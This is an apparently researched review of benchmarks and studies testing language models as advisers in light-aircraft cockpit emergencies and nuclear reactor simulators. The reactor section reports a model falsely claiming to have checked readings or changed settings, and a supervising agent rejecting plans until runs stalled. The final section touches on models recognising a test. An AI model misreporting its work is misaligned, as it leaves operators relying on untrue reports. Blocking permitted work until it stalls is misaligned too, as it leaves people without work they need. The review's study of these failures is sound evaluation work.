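|---|---|---|
| An action that must come first | Set the best glide speed after an engine failure in the Cessna | The most important task is to keep flying the aeroplane |
| A setting that is never allowed | Shutting down the Piper's working engine | The shutdown steps apply only to the failed engine |
| A setting that is forbidden under some condition | Opening the Cessna's vents while a fire is burning | The crew must make sure the fire is out before letting in outside air |

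Before the evaluation, the researchers checked the tasks with two simple programs. A do-nothing solver submitted without touching a switch, and a pass would mean the task rewarded inaction. A reference solver carried out the handbook procedure. If it failed, either the task was impossible or the scoring was wrong. During development, the researchers also had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, try the tasks to expose leaked answers and scoring loopholes, and they left it out of the evaluation.

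These checks make the scores more trustworthy, but the reference solver also limits the test to emergencies that the handbook procedure solves.

### An electrical fire from the first warning to the end

The captain gives the model one instruction, and the warning panel shows an electrical fire. In outline, a successful run goes like this:

1. Turn off the standby battery, then the master switch.
2. Close the vents and turn off the cabin heat and air.
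3. Set off the fire extinguisher.
4. Turn off the avionics, which include the radios and navigation equipment, and the eight remaining electrical loads. The simulated fire now goes out.
5. Read the warning panel to confirm that the fire is out.
6. Open the vents and turn the cabin heat and air back on.
7. Check the circuit breakers, then restore the master switch, the standby battery and the avionics.
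8. Submit, which ends the run and starts the scoring.

The failed run by deepseek-v4-pro went wrong at the first step, when the model left the standby battery armed. It had a good chance to recover just before opening the vents, when it looked up the battery's status, which showed it was still armed, but it carried on. It then made five forbidden settings in a row while the fire warning was still lit.

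In another run, the same model made the opposite mistake with the same switch. It left the standby battery off while restoring power, on the grounds that turning it off "was part of the electrical fire procedure". The model evidently had to identify the right switch position at each stage, as well as the battery's importance.

Other models misread the warning too. In one run, qwen3.7-max read the fire warning on turn 19 and submitted on turn 20. It also described a lit warning as probably "latched", meaning that the light stays on after the fire is out. The model could have tested this by rechecking the switches, one of which was still in the wrong position.

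Nine of the 12 models never succeeded in an electrical-fire task. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate at 47% of its runs, followed by deepseek-v4-pro (the model that left its Cessna burning) at 13% and GLM-5.1 at 3%.

### How the models did

Each model attempted each task three times, and 1,024 of the 2,628 runs succeeded. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest safety-gated success rate, at 72.6%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B the lowest, at 12.3%. The table shows the three best models on each emergency.

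| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6-sol | gemini-3.5-flash | qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna: engine failure in flight, restart | 10 | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| Cessna: engine fire | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cessna: engine failure just after take-off | 2 | 33% | 83% | 17% |
| Cessna: landing without engine power | 8 | 92% | 25% | 25% |
| Cessna: electrical fire | 10 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Cessna: voltage fault | 4 | 42% | 25% | 42% |
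| Piper: engine failure in flight, shutdown | 12 | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| Piper: engine failure during take-off | 11 | 91% | 73% | 82% |
| Piper: lowering the gear by the emergency method | 3 | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Piper: engine fire | 4 | 8% | 67% | 8% |
| Piper: alternator failure | 5 | 93% | 80% | 100% |
| Piper: propeller turning too fast | 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| **All tasks** | **73** | **72.6%** | **59.4%** | **58.9%** |

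A flying club that looked only at the overall figure of 72.6% would miss large differences between aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol put out every engine fire in the Cessna but succeeded in only one of 12 runs with an engine fire in the Piper.

The overall score also depends on how many variants the designers made of each emergency. Engine failures in the Piper account for 23 of the 73 tasks, and GPT-5.6-sol is very good at them. If each of the 12 emergencies counted equally, its score would drop to 65.6%. If those 12 were a random sample of handbook emergencies, the 95% confidence interval around that average would be roughly 46% to 85%. They aren't, but an interval that wide is still a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between models.

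The difference between two models' scores can depend on how the results are weighted. GLM-5.1 leads GLM-5.2 by 7 points when every task counts equally, mostly because it was far better at shutting down a failed engine in the Piper. When every emergency counts equally, GLM-5.2 leads by about one point.

GPT-5.6-sol completed 39 of the 73 tasks in all three runs, for a pass^3 of 53.4%. Its success rate across all runs was 72.6%, which would produce a pass^3 of only about 38% (0.726³) if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent. The actual pass^3 was higher because the model's failures cluster in particular tasks. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs.

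Failures are easier to manage when they recur on the same tasks, because an operator can keep a model away from an emergency that it always gets wrong. A model that fails unpredictably may pass its acceptance test and then fail in the air. The runners-up, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash, have almost the same success rate, but qwen3.7-max is more consistent. It completed 37 tasks in all three runs, compared with 31 for gemini-3.5-flash. When qwen3.7-max missed a goal or broke a safety rule, it did the same in another run of that task 88% of the time, compared with 56% for gemini-3.5-flash.

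Yuan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to a low 0.2. In 31% of the combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed, so a low temperature doesn't make a model reliable.

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 66.6% met every critical goal but missed at least one other required end state. The remaining third either missed a critical goal or met every goal but broke a safety rule.

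Some missed end states are more serious than others. After an electrical fire, the required end state includes turning the cabin heat back on. A run that puts out the fire and restores power but leaves the heater off fails, just like one that lets air into a burning cabin. Under the Cessna handbook, restoring power is necessary only if the crew needs it to reach an airport, and few pilots would call a cold cabin a failure. An agency that used the safety-gated success rate to choose a model should also look at which goals the failed runs missed.

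These scores are for the models that Yuan and colleagues tested. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast. In early December 2026, there appeared to be no public score for it on cockpit emergencies. It may well do better, but the results so far give no reason to assume that it would improve equally on every emergency.

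### Forgotten steps and mistaken reasons

To find out why runs failed, Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that return their reasoning as text: qwen3.7-max, deepseek-v4-pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They sorted the failures into six types, and one run could show more than one.

The most common type, in 54.4% of the runs, was inconsistent execution. The model omitted a step it had carried out in another run of the same emergency, or set a switch correctly and then changed it to a wrong position without giving a reason. A separate count for all 12 models compared only runs of the identical task. For ten of the models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the same model had carried out in at least one of its other two runs. The share was 88% for GPT-5.6-sol, although it omitted few steps overall.

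These models had therefore produced the right setting before, so more training on aviation facts might not help much with such omissions. A checklist that someone ticks off might help, and crews have used checklists for this purpose for decades.

The second most common type, in 39.1% of the runs, was a departure from the handbook for a stated reason. The researchers found five reasons that at least three of the four models shared.

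| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna: electrical fire | Keep the vents closed until the fire is out | Opened the vents while the warning was lit | To clear the smoke |
| Cessna: after the fire | Restore the heat, standby battery and avionics if power is needed | Left one or more of them off | It seemed safer after a fire |
| Cessna: voltage fault | Turn off the first group of avionics | Left it on | The crew needs radios and navigation |
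| Piper: engine fire | Open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of oxygen |
| Piper: propeller turning too fast | Reduce power and airspeed, and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The speed control seemed to have failed |

All five reasons make sense as general knowledge about fires and machines. Someone who hadn't read the Piper handbook might well close the cowl flap. Qwen3.7-max gave this reason in all 11 of its failed runs on that emergency. The propeller case is more alarming because the remedy was much worse than the fault. In one deepseek-v4-pro run, the propeller speed was 2,710 revolutions per minute, just above the limit of 2,700, and the model concluded that the speed control wasn't working.

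The researchers also counted each unmet goal and broken safety rule in the 557 runs and recorded whether the model had written a reason for it.

| Model | Success rate | Failures without a written reason | Failures with a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 526 | 164 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 241 | 157 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 109 | 152 |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 114 | 117 |

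Failures for which the model gave no reason fell by 78% from the weakest model to the strongest, while failures for which it gave a reason fell by only 29%. Stronger models seem to forget much less but share many of the weaker models' mistaken beliefs. The division between the two kinds of failure is approximate because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions, but the drop in failures without a stated reason is still too large to dismiss.

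Yuan and colleagues then looked at the 20 tasks in the four templates where the shared reasons occurred. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks. It succeeded in 80% of its runs on a comparison group of 20 other tasks, chosen so that the four weakest models had done about as badly on them as on the first 20. Across all 12 models, each additional 10 percentage points of overall success was associated with about 4 more points on the first group and about 14 more on the comparison group.

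This is good evidence that general improvement helps less where common sense conflicts with the handbook, but the two groups of tasks are imperfectly matched. The weakest models succeeded in only about 5% of runs in both groups. Scores this close to zero can make two groups look equally hard when one is much harder. In addition, half of the 20 tasks are electrical fires, which require a long procedure with many chances to miss a switch, so length may account for some of the gap.

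Most of the real emergencies that Burian and colleagues examined didn't fit the textbook, and crews needed judgement to handle them. The conflict between common sense and the handbook is therefore not a good reason to train models to distrust common sense. A useful adviser would follow the handbook when it applies and notice when it doesn't. *AeroCopilotBench* tests only whether a model follows the handbook when it applies.

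### How the test differs from a real cockpit

The models had no checklist, although their training data may have included the public handbooks. A pilot using the Cessna handbook should memorise the immediate actions, which are in bold, but can read the others from the page.

A checklist would probably raise the scores, especially by preventing omissions. It's harder to predict whether it would stop a model from closing the cowl flap. The model in the burning Cessna was shown a lit fire warning five times and explained it away, so it might do the same with an instruction. Running the same 73 tasks with the relevant handbook page in the prompt would settle this. It would also show whether a model fails because it lacks the procedure or because it doesn't follow it.

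The test is also unrealistic because the captain stays silent, and the prompt tells the model not to ask questions. A real captain could stop the model from opening the vents, but might also interrupt at a bad moment.

Time matters much less in the simulator than in the air because no clock is running. The model can write up to 16,384 tokens (fragments of words) in each response, and the researchers set its reasoning effort to high. A pilot whose engine stops just after take-off has to act almost at once. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only a third of its runs on that emergency in the Cessna even with time to think, so a deadline would be unlikely to improve its results.

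The simulated fire goes out when the switches are in the right positions, while a real one may keep burning after the crew has done everything correctly. The fixed rules make the comparison fair because every model faces the same emergency, but no model has to decide what to do when the right procedure fails.

Finally, the test includes no airliners, which have more systems and more automation and whose crews train under different rules. Shutting down the correct engine in a Piper doesn't show that a model could do the same in an airliner.

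### An assistant that can consult the manuals

In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that can consult the manuals while a human pilot flies the aircraft. They connected GPT-4o to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, and used a simulated Airbus A320neo.

The assistant watches for cockpit warnings and stays quiet until one appears or the pilot asks for help. It then works in four steps:

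1. It collects the flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports.
2. It searches the aircraft manuals and regulations for the 10 passages that best match the situation.
3. It sends these passages to GPT-4o together with the flight data.
4. It displays a short recommendation, and the pilot can ask further questions.

Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two simulated emergencies. In the first, on a flight from Miami to San Francisco, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the aircraft could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to continue the landing because more systems might fail if the flight went on.

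In the second case, the crew has to weigh landing with weakened brakes against staying in the air with a failing aircraft. A list of switch positions doesn't resolve that choice, and *AeroCopilotBench* leaves this kind of advice to the captain.

All three pilots valued the advice on where to divert and wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its recommendations resolved the emergency faster than those who didn't. But with only three pilots, at least one of those groups had a single member. The study had no answer key, no success rate and no comparison flights without the assistant. It shows that such a system can work in a simulator and that a few pilots found it useful.

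An assistant that can search documents can still give bad advice. In *A Pilot Study*, an experiment with 23 pilots, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues found that a voice assistant with access to the aircraft's manual led directly to two simulated crashes.

The Stanford laboratory behind *LeRAAT* has since tested an assistant that searches manuals in a real aircraft. Beach (2026) reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two designed scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. The team wanted to measure the assistant's effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing failures, and was still analysing the results in January 2026. Schlichting and colleagues expect assistants to be most useful to private pilots, who usually have far less training than test pilots,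 so even a clear result from the Learjet study would need to be repeated with private pilots.

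## Reactor simulators and nuclear operating procedures

A pilot can handle the Cessna's electrical fire with a single checklist, but a crew in a reactor accident may work through three or four procedures with dozens of steps each. Many of those steps send the crew to a different procedure depending on an instrument reading, so an adviser in a control room has to know which procedure the crew should be using as well as which step comes next.

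### What a control-room crew does

In a typical US control room, a senior reactor operator reads the procedure aloud and directs the others. A reactor operator watches the reactor side of the plant, and a balance-of-plant operator watches the steam and turbine side. When an alarm sounds, they turn to a procedure for that alarm or for an abnormal condition such as a leak. If the reactor trips (shuts down), they move to a general emergency procedure. They first confirm that the safety systems are working, then answer questions about pressure, radiation and water levels to find the procedure for the particular accident. A foldout page lists conditions that the crew must also watch for while working through the numbered steps.

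*A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control* (LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues, 2015) describes six control-room emergencies in unusual detail. The researchers, at Idaho National Laboratory, were testing new overview displays rather than a language model, but their scenarios show what experts put into a control-room test. Each scenario lists the starting state, the faults and when to introduce them, the alarms, the expected path through the procedures, the timing and the actions to score.

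One of the six is a steam generator tube rupture, the accident that Hildebrandt and Arigi had Claude write about. Radioactive water leaks from the reactor side of the plant into the steam side. The crew has to shut down the reactor, work out which generator is leaking, close it off, and cool the reactor and lower its pressure until the leak stops.

The plant in this scenario has three steam generators, and the leak in generator B grows over 30 minutes to 420 gallons a minute. A pressure gauge fails first, which gives the crew another problem to handle. The table lists the stages of the event, with a mistake that an adviser could plausibly make at each one. These mistakes are illustrations, not test results.

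| Stage | What the crew sees | Good advice | A plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge fails | One pressure reading drops to the bottom of its scale, and a second gauge stays normal | Compare the two and report a failed instrument | Treating the low reading as a real loss of pressure |
| Gauge returns | The reading jumps, and relief valve alarms sound | Recognise the cause and close the block valves | Responding to a pressure surge that isn't happening |
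| Leak appears | A charging pump alarm, six or seven minutes after the leak starts | Treat it as a new fault and open the leakage procedure | Blaming the faulty gauge again |
| Diagnosis | High radiation in a steam line | Identify a tube rupture | Looking for a leak inside the reactor building |
| Shutdown | The leak outgrows the supply of replacement water | Trip the reactor by hand | Waiting for more evidence until it trips automatically |
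| Isolation | Abnormal readings on generator B | Close off B and keep feeding the other two | Closing off the wrong generator, or all three |
| Cooling | Core temperature and a target in the procedure | Choose the right target and release steam from the intact generators | Reading the wrong target temperature |

The third stage could be particularly difficult for a language model because the crew has just learned that one set of alarms was false, and the next alarm is real. In the cockpit tests, models explained away a lit fire warning even when no earlier alarm had proved false.

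The scenario lists 16 actions that experts chose in advance and weighted by importance. A researcher marks the actions as the crew performs them, and reviews unclear ones later with an expert and a video recording. An automatic trip leaves the reactor as safely shut down as a manual one, but LeBlanc and colleagues count it as a failure because the crew should have acted sooner.

The researchers also black out the control panels three times during each scenario and ask the operators questions, such as whether a water level is rising or which procedure they are following. Designers could ask a language model the same questions to find out whether it misread the plant or read it correctly but chose badly.

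The harder version of the scenario has a larger leak of 715 gallons a minute, a failed cooling pump and a safety valve that doesn't close properly after the trip. So much water flows through the plant after the trip that the radiation reading falls, and an adviser that relied on radiation alone might conclude that the leak was stopping. The faulty valve also makes one water level rise when it should be dropping, and the crew eventually has to switch from the tube rupture procedure to another one.

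LeBlanc and colleagues wrote these scenarios so that a crew with a day and a half of training on the plant could succeed by following the procedures. The scenarios therefore test whether someone can find and follow the right procedure, but not whether they can work out what to do when no procedure fits.

### Language models in simulated reactors

Two research groups have tested language models as assistants for reactor operators. At the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, Lee, Cha and colleagues built an assistant that consults documents and sends commands to a simulator (*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, 2025). A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared a single model with a team of three.

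Xiao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing built EvoTaskTree, which drafts emergency advice (*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, 2025). Xiao, Tong and colleagues built a system that predicts when an operator is likely to make a mistake (*NuHF-Claw*, 2026).

| Test | Plant model | Source of the scenarios | How the researchers judged success | Licensed operators |
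|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-operation assistant | Basic training simulator of a small reactor | Two tasks set by the researchers | Whether it handled a fault and wrote a procedure | None mentioned |
| One model or three | The same simulator | The simulator's trip-and-restart exercise | How much of the task the system completed | None mentioned |
| EvoTaskTree | Simplified plant built with a video-game library | 38 cases by unnamed writers | Experts marked answers right or wrong | None mentioned |
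| NuHF-Claw | Full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor | The plant's shutdown test procedures | Whether predicted times and workload matched the measured ones | None; graduate students took part |

In the first of two experiments, the reactor-operation assistant had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the reaction. It could use plant documents and a program that predicts future readings. In the second experiment, it had to write a new procedure modelled on one in the manual, without extra training.

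Slides by Cha (2026), which share the follow-up's title, give success rates of 96.67% for abnormal situations and 100% for writing procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency distributes this simulator to teach basic principles. It models a small reactor with an electrical output of 45 megawatts and is much simpler than the simulators used in operator licensing tests. In the second experiment, the manual supplied the pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model could write a procedure for a fault that no manual covers.

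*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), a related study on the same simulator, found a more worrying problem. A model carrying out a written procedure for changing power, with a person approving each step, sometimes reported that it had checked a reading or changed a setting when it had done neither. It did the work only after someone noticed and told it to try again. In a tube rupture, a false report that generator B was closed off could lead the crew to move on while the leak continued.

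The same researchers simulated a break in a main steam line and told the model to diagnose the reactor and start cooling it if a shutdown looked likely. A separate neural network made the diagnosis, and the model then started the cooling. The instruction already gave the right response, so the model had little to decide. The cooling didn't prevent the shutdown, which the researchers attribute to limits of the simulator.

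Cha and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a sequence of 26 steps and 66 actions for tripping a reactor, restarting it and returning it to full power. In one design, a single copy of the model did everything. In the other, a planner looked up the procedure and proposed actions, a leader approved or rejected them, and an executor carried them out. Over 100 runs of each design, the completion rate was 66.12% for the single model and 78.46% for the team of three.

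The paper defines this rate as the percentage of runs completed successfully, but 100 runs can't produce a figure of 66.12%. The figure is more likely the average share of the task that each run completed. If so, the results don't show how many runs returned the reactor to full power, and a system could score 78% without ever finishing the task.

The running times are also hard to interpret. An average run took less than four minutes, but in the related study it took about 25 minutes just to bring this simulated reactor from zero to 8% power. The later runs may have used accelerated time, or the system may have moved to its next step before the plant had responded to its commands.

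Most failures occurred in the second half of the sequence, where each step depends heavily on earlier ones. The single model lost track of limits it had looked up earlier. In the team, the leader blocked some bad plans, but sometimes it kept rejecting the planner's proposals until the run stalled. Stalling is fairly harmless during a restart, when the operators can wait, but during a tube rupture the leak would continue.

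The leader and the planner also ran on the same model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is wrong about a valve, both copies are likely to make the same mistake, and the approval step won't catch it. A second human operator is more independent, although people who trained together can share mistakes too.

**EvoTaskTree.** An event tree is a diagram that safety analysts use to trace an accident. It starts with a fault, such as a large coolant leak, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o three tasks based on such trees:

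1. Break the initial fault into more specific types, such as the rupture of one tube or several.
2. List, in order, the systems and actions that determine how the accident develops.
3. Recommend what the operators should do.

During training, the system left the model unchanged and stored its correct answers in one library and its mistakes in another. For each new case, it retrieved the most similar example from each library and added both examples to the prompt.

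The abstract reports accuracy of "up to 100%" on unfamiliar incidents. That figure comes from the first task, which had three test cases. The best result on each of the other two tasks was six out of seven (85.7%), which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The comparison with simpler prompts is more useful. On the second task, GPT-4o got none of the seven cases right with a bare task description, at most three with detailed instructions, and six with the libraries. This is decent evidence that worked examples help a model produce answers in the form that analysts expect. On the recommendations, GPT-4o got five cases right with detailed instructions and only one more with the libraries.

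The recommendations were not hard to get right. GPT-4o's long answers sometimes stopped midway, so for at least part of the evaluation, the researchers judged only the first step. Their main example combines a tube rupture with a broken steam line. The recommended actions are to confirm the event, shut down the reactor, start safety injection and make sure the backup pumps are feeding "the steam generator". They don't specify which generator is leaking or include stopping the feed to it. In the scenario by LeBlanc and colleagues, this is one of the main things the crew has to get right.

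The **NuHF-Claw** test used the most realistic plant, a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese helium-cooled reactor design. The system has four parts. The first matches each procedure step to the buttons and screens the operator needs. The second simulates the operator's attention and memory to predict how long the step will take. The third uses a language model to estimate the likelihood of an error. The fourth combines these estimates and, if the risk is too high, prevents the system from acting without a person's approval.

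Three graduate students in nuclear science followed the shutdown procedures, with a financial or similar incentive for speed to put them under pressure. Later in the paper, Xiao and colleagues mention six participants, which would fit better with their figure of about three hours of recordings from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' cursor movements and the predicted workload matched their questionnaire answers.

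These results concern the prediction of human behaviour, not the quality of advice. According to the abstract, the system can "dynamically constrain unsafe autonomous recommendations", but the results include no example of an unsafe recommendation being blocked, and nobody compared students who had the system's help with students who didn't. Still, one sequence of screens took 11 consecutive interactions, so an operator who is given a correct instruction may face a long search, a difficulty that a text-only test would miss.

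The students also carried a paper card on which they circled each action before doing it and crossed it off afterwards. The researchers credit the card with eliminating forgotten steps. Any electronic assistant meant to prevent omissions should have to outperform the card.

Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, address another weakness of these tests, that the final result can hide how a model reached it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose actions in a simulated abnormal event and recorded each action with the procedure step, the plant's state before and after, and the reason for any rejection. Such a log could distinguish a timely manual trip from a late automatic one. The automatic checks reject actions that have the wrong format or that the simulator can't perform, but they don't yet check whether an action fits the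 current step. The researchers built the log for later studies and didn't set out to measure the model's performance.

### What the knowledge tests cover

The knowledge tests are larger and have better statistics. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) has 1,239 questions based on a single nuclear engineering textbook: 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 calculations and 283 questions that need an answer of a few words. Experts wrote some of the questions, the calculations came from the textbook's exercises, and Llama 3 70B drafted the rest. One question is what nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons are called (isotopes).

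Yuchi and colleagues ran nine models three times each. The best four (gpt-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Nemotron-3 Super) all scored between 78% and 80%. Their scores barely changed from run to run, but a different set of 1,239 questions could easily have moved each score by about two points, so the ranking of the four means very little.

EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, has a benchmark covering 35 areas of the power sector. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions. EPRI runs each model several times and reports confidence intervals. Models were considerably less reliable when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a list. EPRI recommends starting with uses where mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage, and keeping engineers in charge of anything that affects safety.

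Of these tests, the closest to a licensing requirement is in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026). The study tested Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on one workstation, on 14 real papers from the NRC's former examination in reactor fundamentals. Candidates needed 80% to pass. The unmodified model answered 52% of the 697 questions correctly and passed none of the papers. After training on similar questions, and with a search of government handbooks, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight.

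That examination left out emergency procedures and was only one part of licensing, so Hwang and colleagues limit their conclusions to general knowledge.

All three tests address only the first of the five claims, which is about the model's knowledge of the material. None of them requires the model to choose between procedures as readings change, carry out a step or help an operator. More runs would make the knowledge score more precise, but it still wouldn't be evidence about execution.

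### How GAINE selects an evaluation

A plant that wants to use a language model needs a way to decide which kinds of test to run. Idaho National Laboratory has proposed one, which Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*. They adapted it from an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms. GAINE is a grid of 24 boxes, and a developer finds the relevant ones in roughly this order:

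1. **Study the work.** Before building the model, analyse what people do in the task it will support. No later test can make up for a badly understood task.
2. **Find the phase.** The developer may be preparing data, developing the model, deploying it or monitoring it in use.
3. **Choose the question.** Verification asks whether the developer built the system correctly. Validation asks whether it works for its purpose. Benchmarking asks how it compares with other systems or earlier versions.
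4. **Choose who judges.** Each combination of phase and question has one box for automated tests and another for human judgement. Human experts are necessary when no objective measure exists or when a wrong answer could affect safety.
5. **Match the effort to the risk.** A minor update to a document search tool may need only a few boxes, while an adviser for emergencies may need all of them.

Each box names only a family of methods, so the developer then has to choose a specific test. One of the paper's two examples is the digitised records of 52 historic research reactors. Many are too unusual for software to sort, so experts have to classify them before any automated check can begin. The other example is a small language model that searches and summarises NRC documents. In that project, automated measures didn't always agree with human ones, so a model could score well on the automated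 measures without earning its users' trust.

Neither example involves an emergency, and the framework doesn't specify where expert-written scenarios belong. For a tube rupture adviser that is ready for deployment, the closest fit is box 7b, in which users try the system in their normal work. A crew could run through scenarios like those of LeBlanc and colleagues with the adviser switched on. Box 11b, which covers comparative studies with people, would suit an experiment in which only some crews have the adviser. Automated runs of the same scenarios without a crew would belong in boxes 7a and 11a.

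GAINE is useful because it lets developers see what they haven't evaluated. For example, a developer who has only a NuclearQAv2 score can see that the deployment boxes are empty. But GAINE has no pass mark and no standard for how many scenarios are enough, or how rare and difficult they should be. Boring and colleagues plan to add guidance on specific measures.

### What is still missing

None of the four simulator tests reports a fault that appeared while the model was already following an emergency procedure, although the NRC requires such a fault in its simulator scenarios for human applicants. Five of EvoTaskTree's 38 cases combine a broken steam line with a tube rupture, but the written descriptions state both faults from the start, whereas a crew would have to discover that there were two.

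The tests also leave out whole crews. In a real control room, a model would advise three or more people, who might disagree with it or with each other, and a recommendation that reached the reactor operator but not the supervisor could cause confusion. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses language models to simulate control-room crews. This may help researchers study teamwork, but it can't show how real operators respond to advice.

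Access to procedures is a harder problem. Hwang and colleagues note that much reactor operating documentation is proprietary, and that power companies often can't send plant documents to an outside company's model. Researchers therefore test with teaching exercises and public handbooks, often using models such as GPT-4o that many plants couldn't connect to their own procedures. A plant could run a better test privately, with its own simulator and a model on its own computers, but outsiders might never see the results.

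The age of the models also limits the results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the group behind both Korean simulator tests with reported completion or success rates was still using it in 2026. Current models might well lose track of fewer limits in a long procedure. The cockpit results suggest they would improve less where their general knowledge conflicts with the procedure, but nobody has shown this for reactors.

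These small studies are best defended as early engineering work. Before anyone can measure how well a model handles a tube rupture, someone has to connect it to a simulator, give it the procedures, translate its decisions into valve and pump commands and record what happens. The studies show that this can be done. They also uncovered failures that a larger test should look for, including false reports of completed actions, forgotten limits and approval loops that never end. A teaching simulator with no licensed crew is a cheap and safe place to find them.

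A larger test needn't cost much in computing, since 10,000 runs of the three-model team would cost roughly $3,300 at about 33 cents each. Realistic simulators, licensed operators and experts who can write and score new emergencies are scarce. The Idaho scenarios are a good starting point because they list the correct actions, but those lists have been public since 2015 and may be in a model's training data.

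## Memorised manuals, reused cases and models that recognise a test

If a model had been trained on the Idaho tube rupture scenario, it could name generator B as the leaking one before receiving any radiation readings. This is an example of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material or the texts behind it. How much contamination distorts a score depends on what was in the training data. Test recognition, in which a model detects that it is being evaluated, is a separate problem because it requires no memory of the material.

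| Situation | Example | Effect on the score | Does the advantage carry over to a real emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the exact question and answer | The Idaho scenario with its list of 16 actions | Raises it | Hardly, because a real leak will differ in its details |
| The model has seen the source manual | The Cessna 172S handbook | Raises it | Yes, if the real aircraft uses the same manual |
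| The model has seen many similar cases | Hundreds of published cases of anaphylaxis | Raises it | Yes for common emergencies, much less for unusual ones |
| The model recognises the test | A vignette that ends with four lettered options | Could raise or lower it | No, because real users don't give the same cues |

Pilots have to memorise parts of their aircraft's handbook and are allowed to use that knowledge in a check flight, so a model that knows the same handbook also has a legitimate skill. Its test score becomes misleading when someone applies it to an aircraft or plant with a different manual. Knowing several manuals can even do harm, as when Claude apparently combined pressure settings from different reactor designs in one scenario.

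### The public handbooks behind the cockpit test

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that both of their aircraft handbooks are public and that they can't rule out that the models saw them in training. They argue that knowing the text of a procedure is different from carrying it out, which in their tasks requires the model to act on the current state of the aircraft.

The argument is strongest where the right action depends on a reading. In the Piper tasks, the failed engine varies, so a model that has memorised the shutdown steps still has to identify which engine to shut down. The argument is weaker for the Cessna's electrical fire, where the procedure is close to a fixed list of switch settings. A model that had memorised the list and could follow it might pass some of those tasks without reading an instrument. Nine of the 12 models never passed an electrical fire task, so if they had been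 exposed to the handbook, it didn't give them a usable copy of the procedure.

For a flying club with the same two aircraft, this kind of contamination is therefore a minor worry. The edition of each manual matters more. The tests follow a Cessna manual from December 2007 and a Piper manual with revisions up to August 2002. If a later revision changed a step, a model could score well on the test and still give outdated advice in flight.

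Exposure will become a bigger problem once Yuan and colleagues release the tasks, scoring code and recorded runs, as they plan to. The recordings include the successful runs, so a future model could train on worked solutions to the exact tasks.

### Forty-eight vignettes, reused for years

Medical researchers have reused one small set of triage cases since 2021. For *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (2021), Levine and Mehrotra, both general internists, wrote 48 vignettes of fewer than 50 words each, with 12 at each of four levels of urgency. They set the answer key, and 21 primary care physicians validated it by judging the cases themselves. Levine and Mehrotra then asked 5,000 adults to judge one case each, before and after an internet search. The search made almost no difference to triage accuracy (74.5% correct before and 74.1% after).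 The paper's supplement lists the vignettes.

Levine, Mehrotra and others later tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the cases. OpenAI engineers told them that none of the cases appeared in the model's training data, an assurance researchers rarely get. GPT-3 correctly sorted 71% of the cases into urgent and non-urgent.

Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together the three models got 92.4% right, about the same as the physicians' 91.3%. Sorich and colleagues attribute the rise since GPT-3 to rapid progress, which probably explains most of it. But the cases had been public for more than three years by then, and the paper reports no check for contamination.

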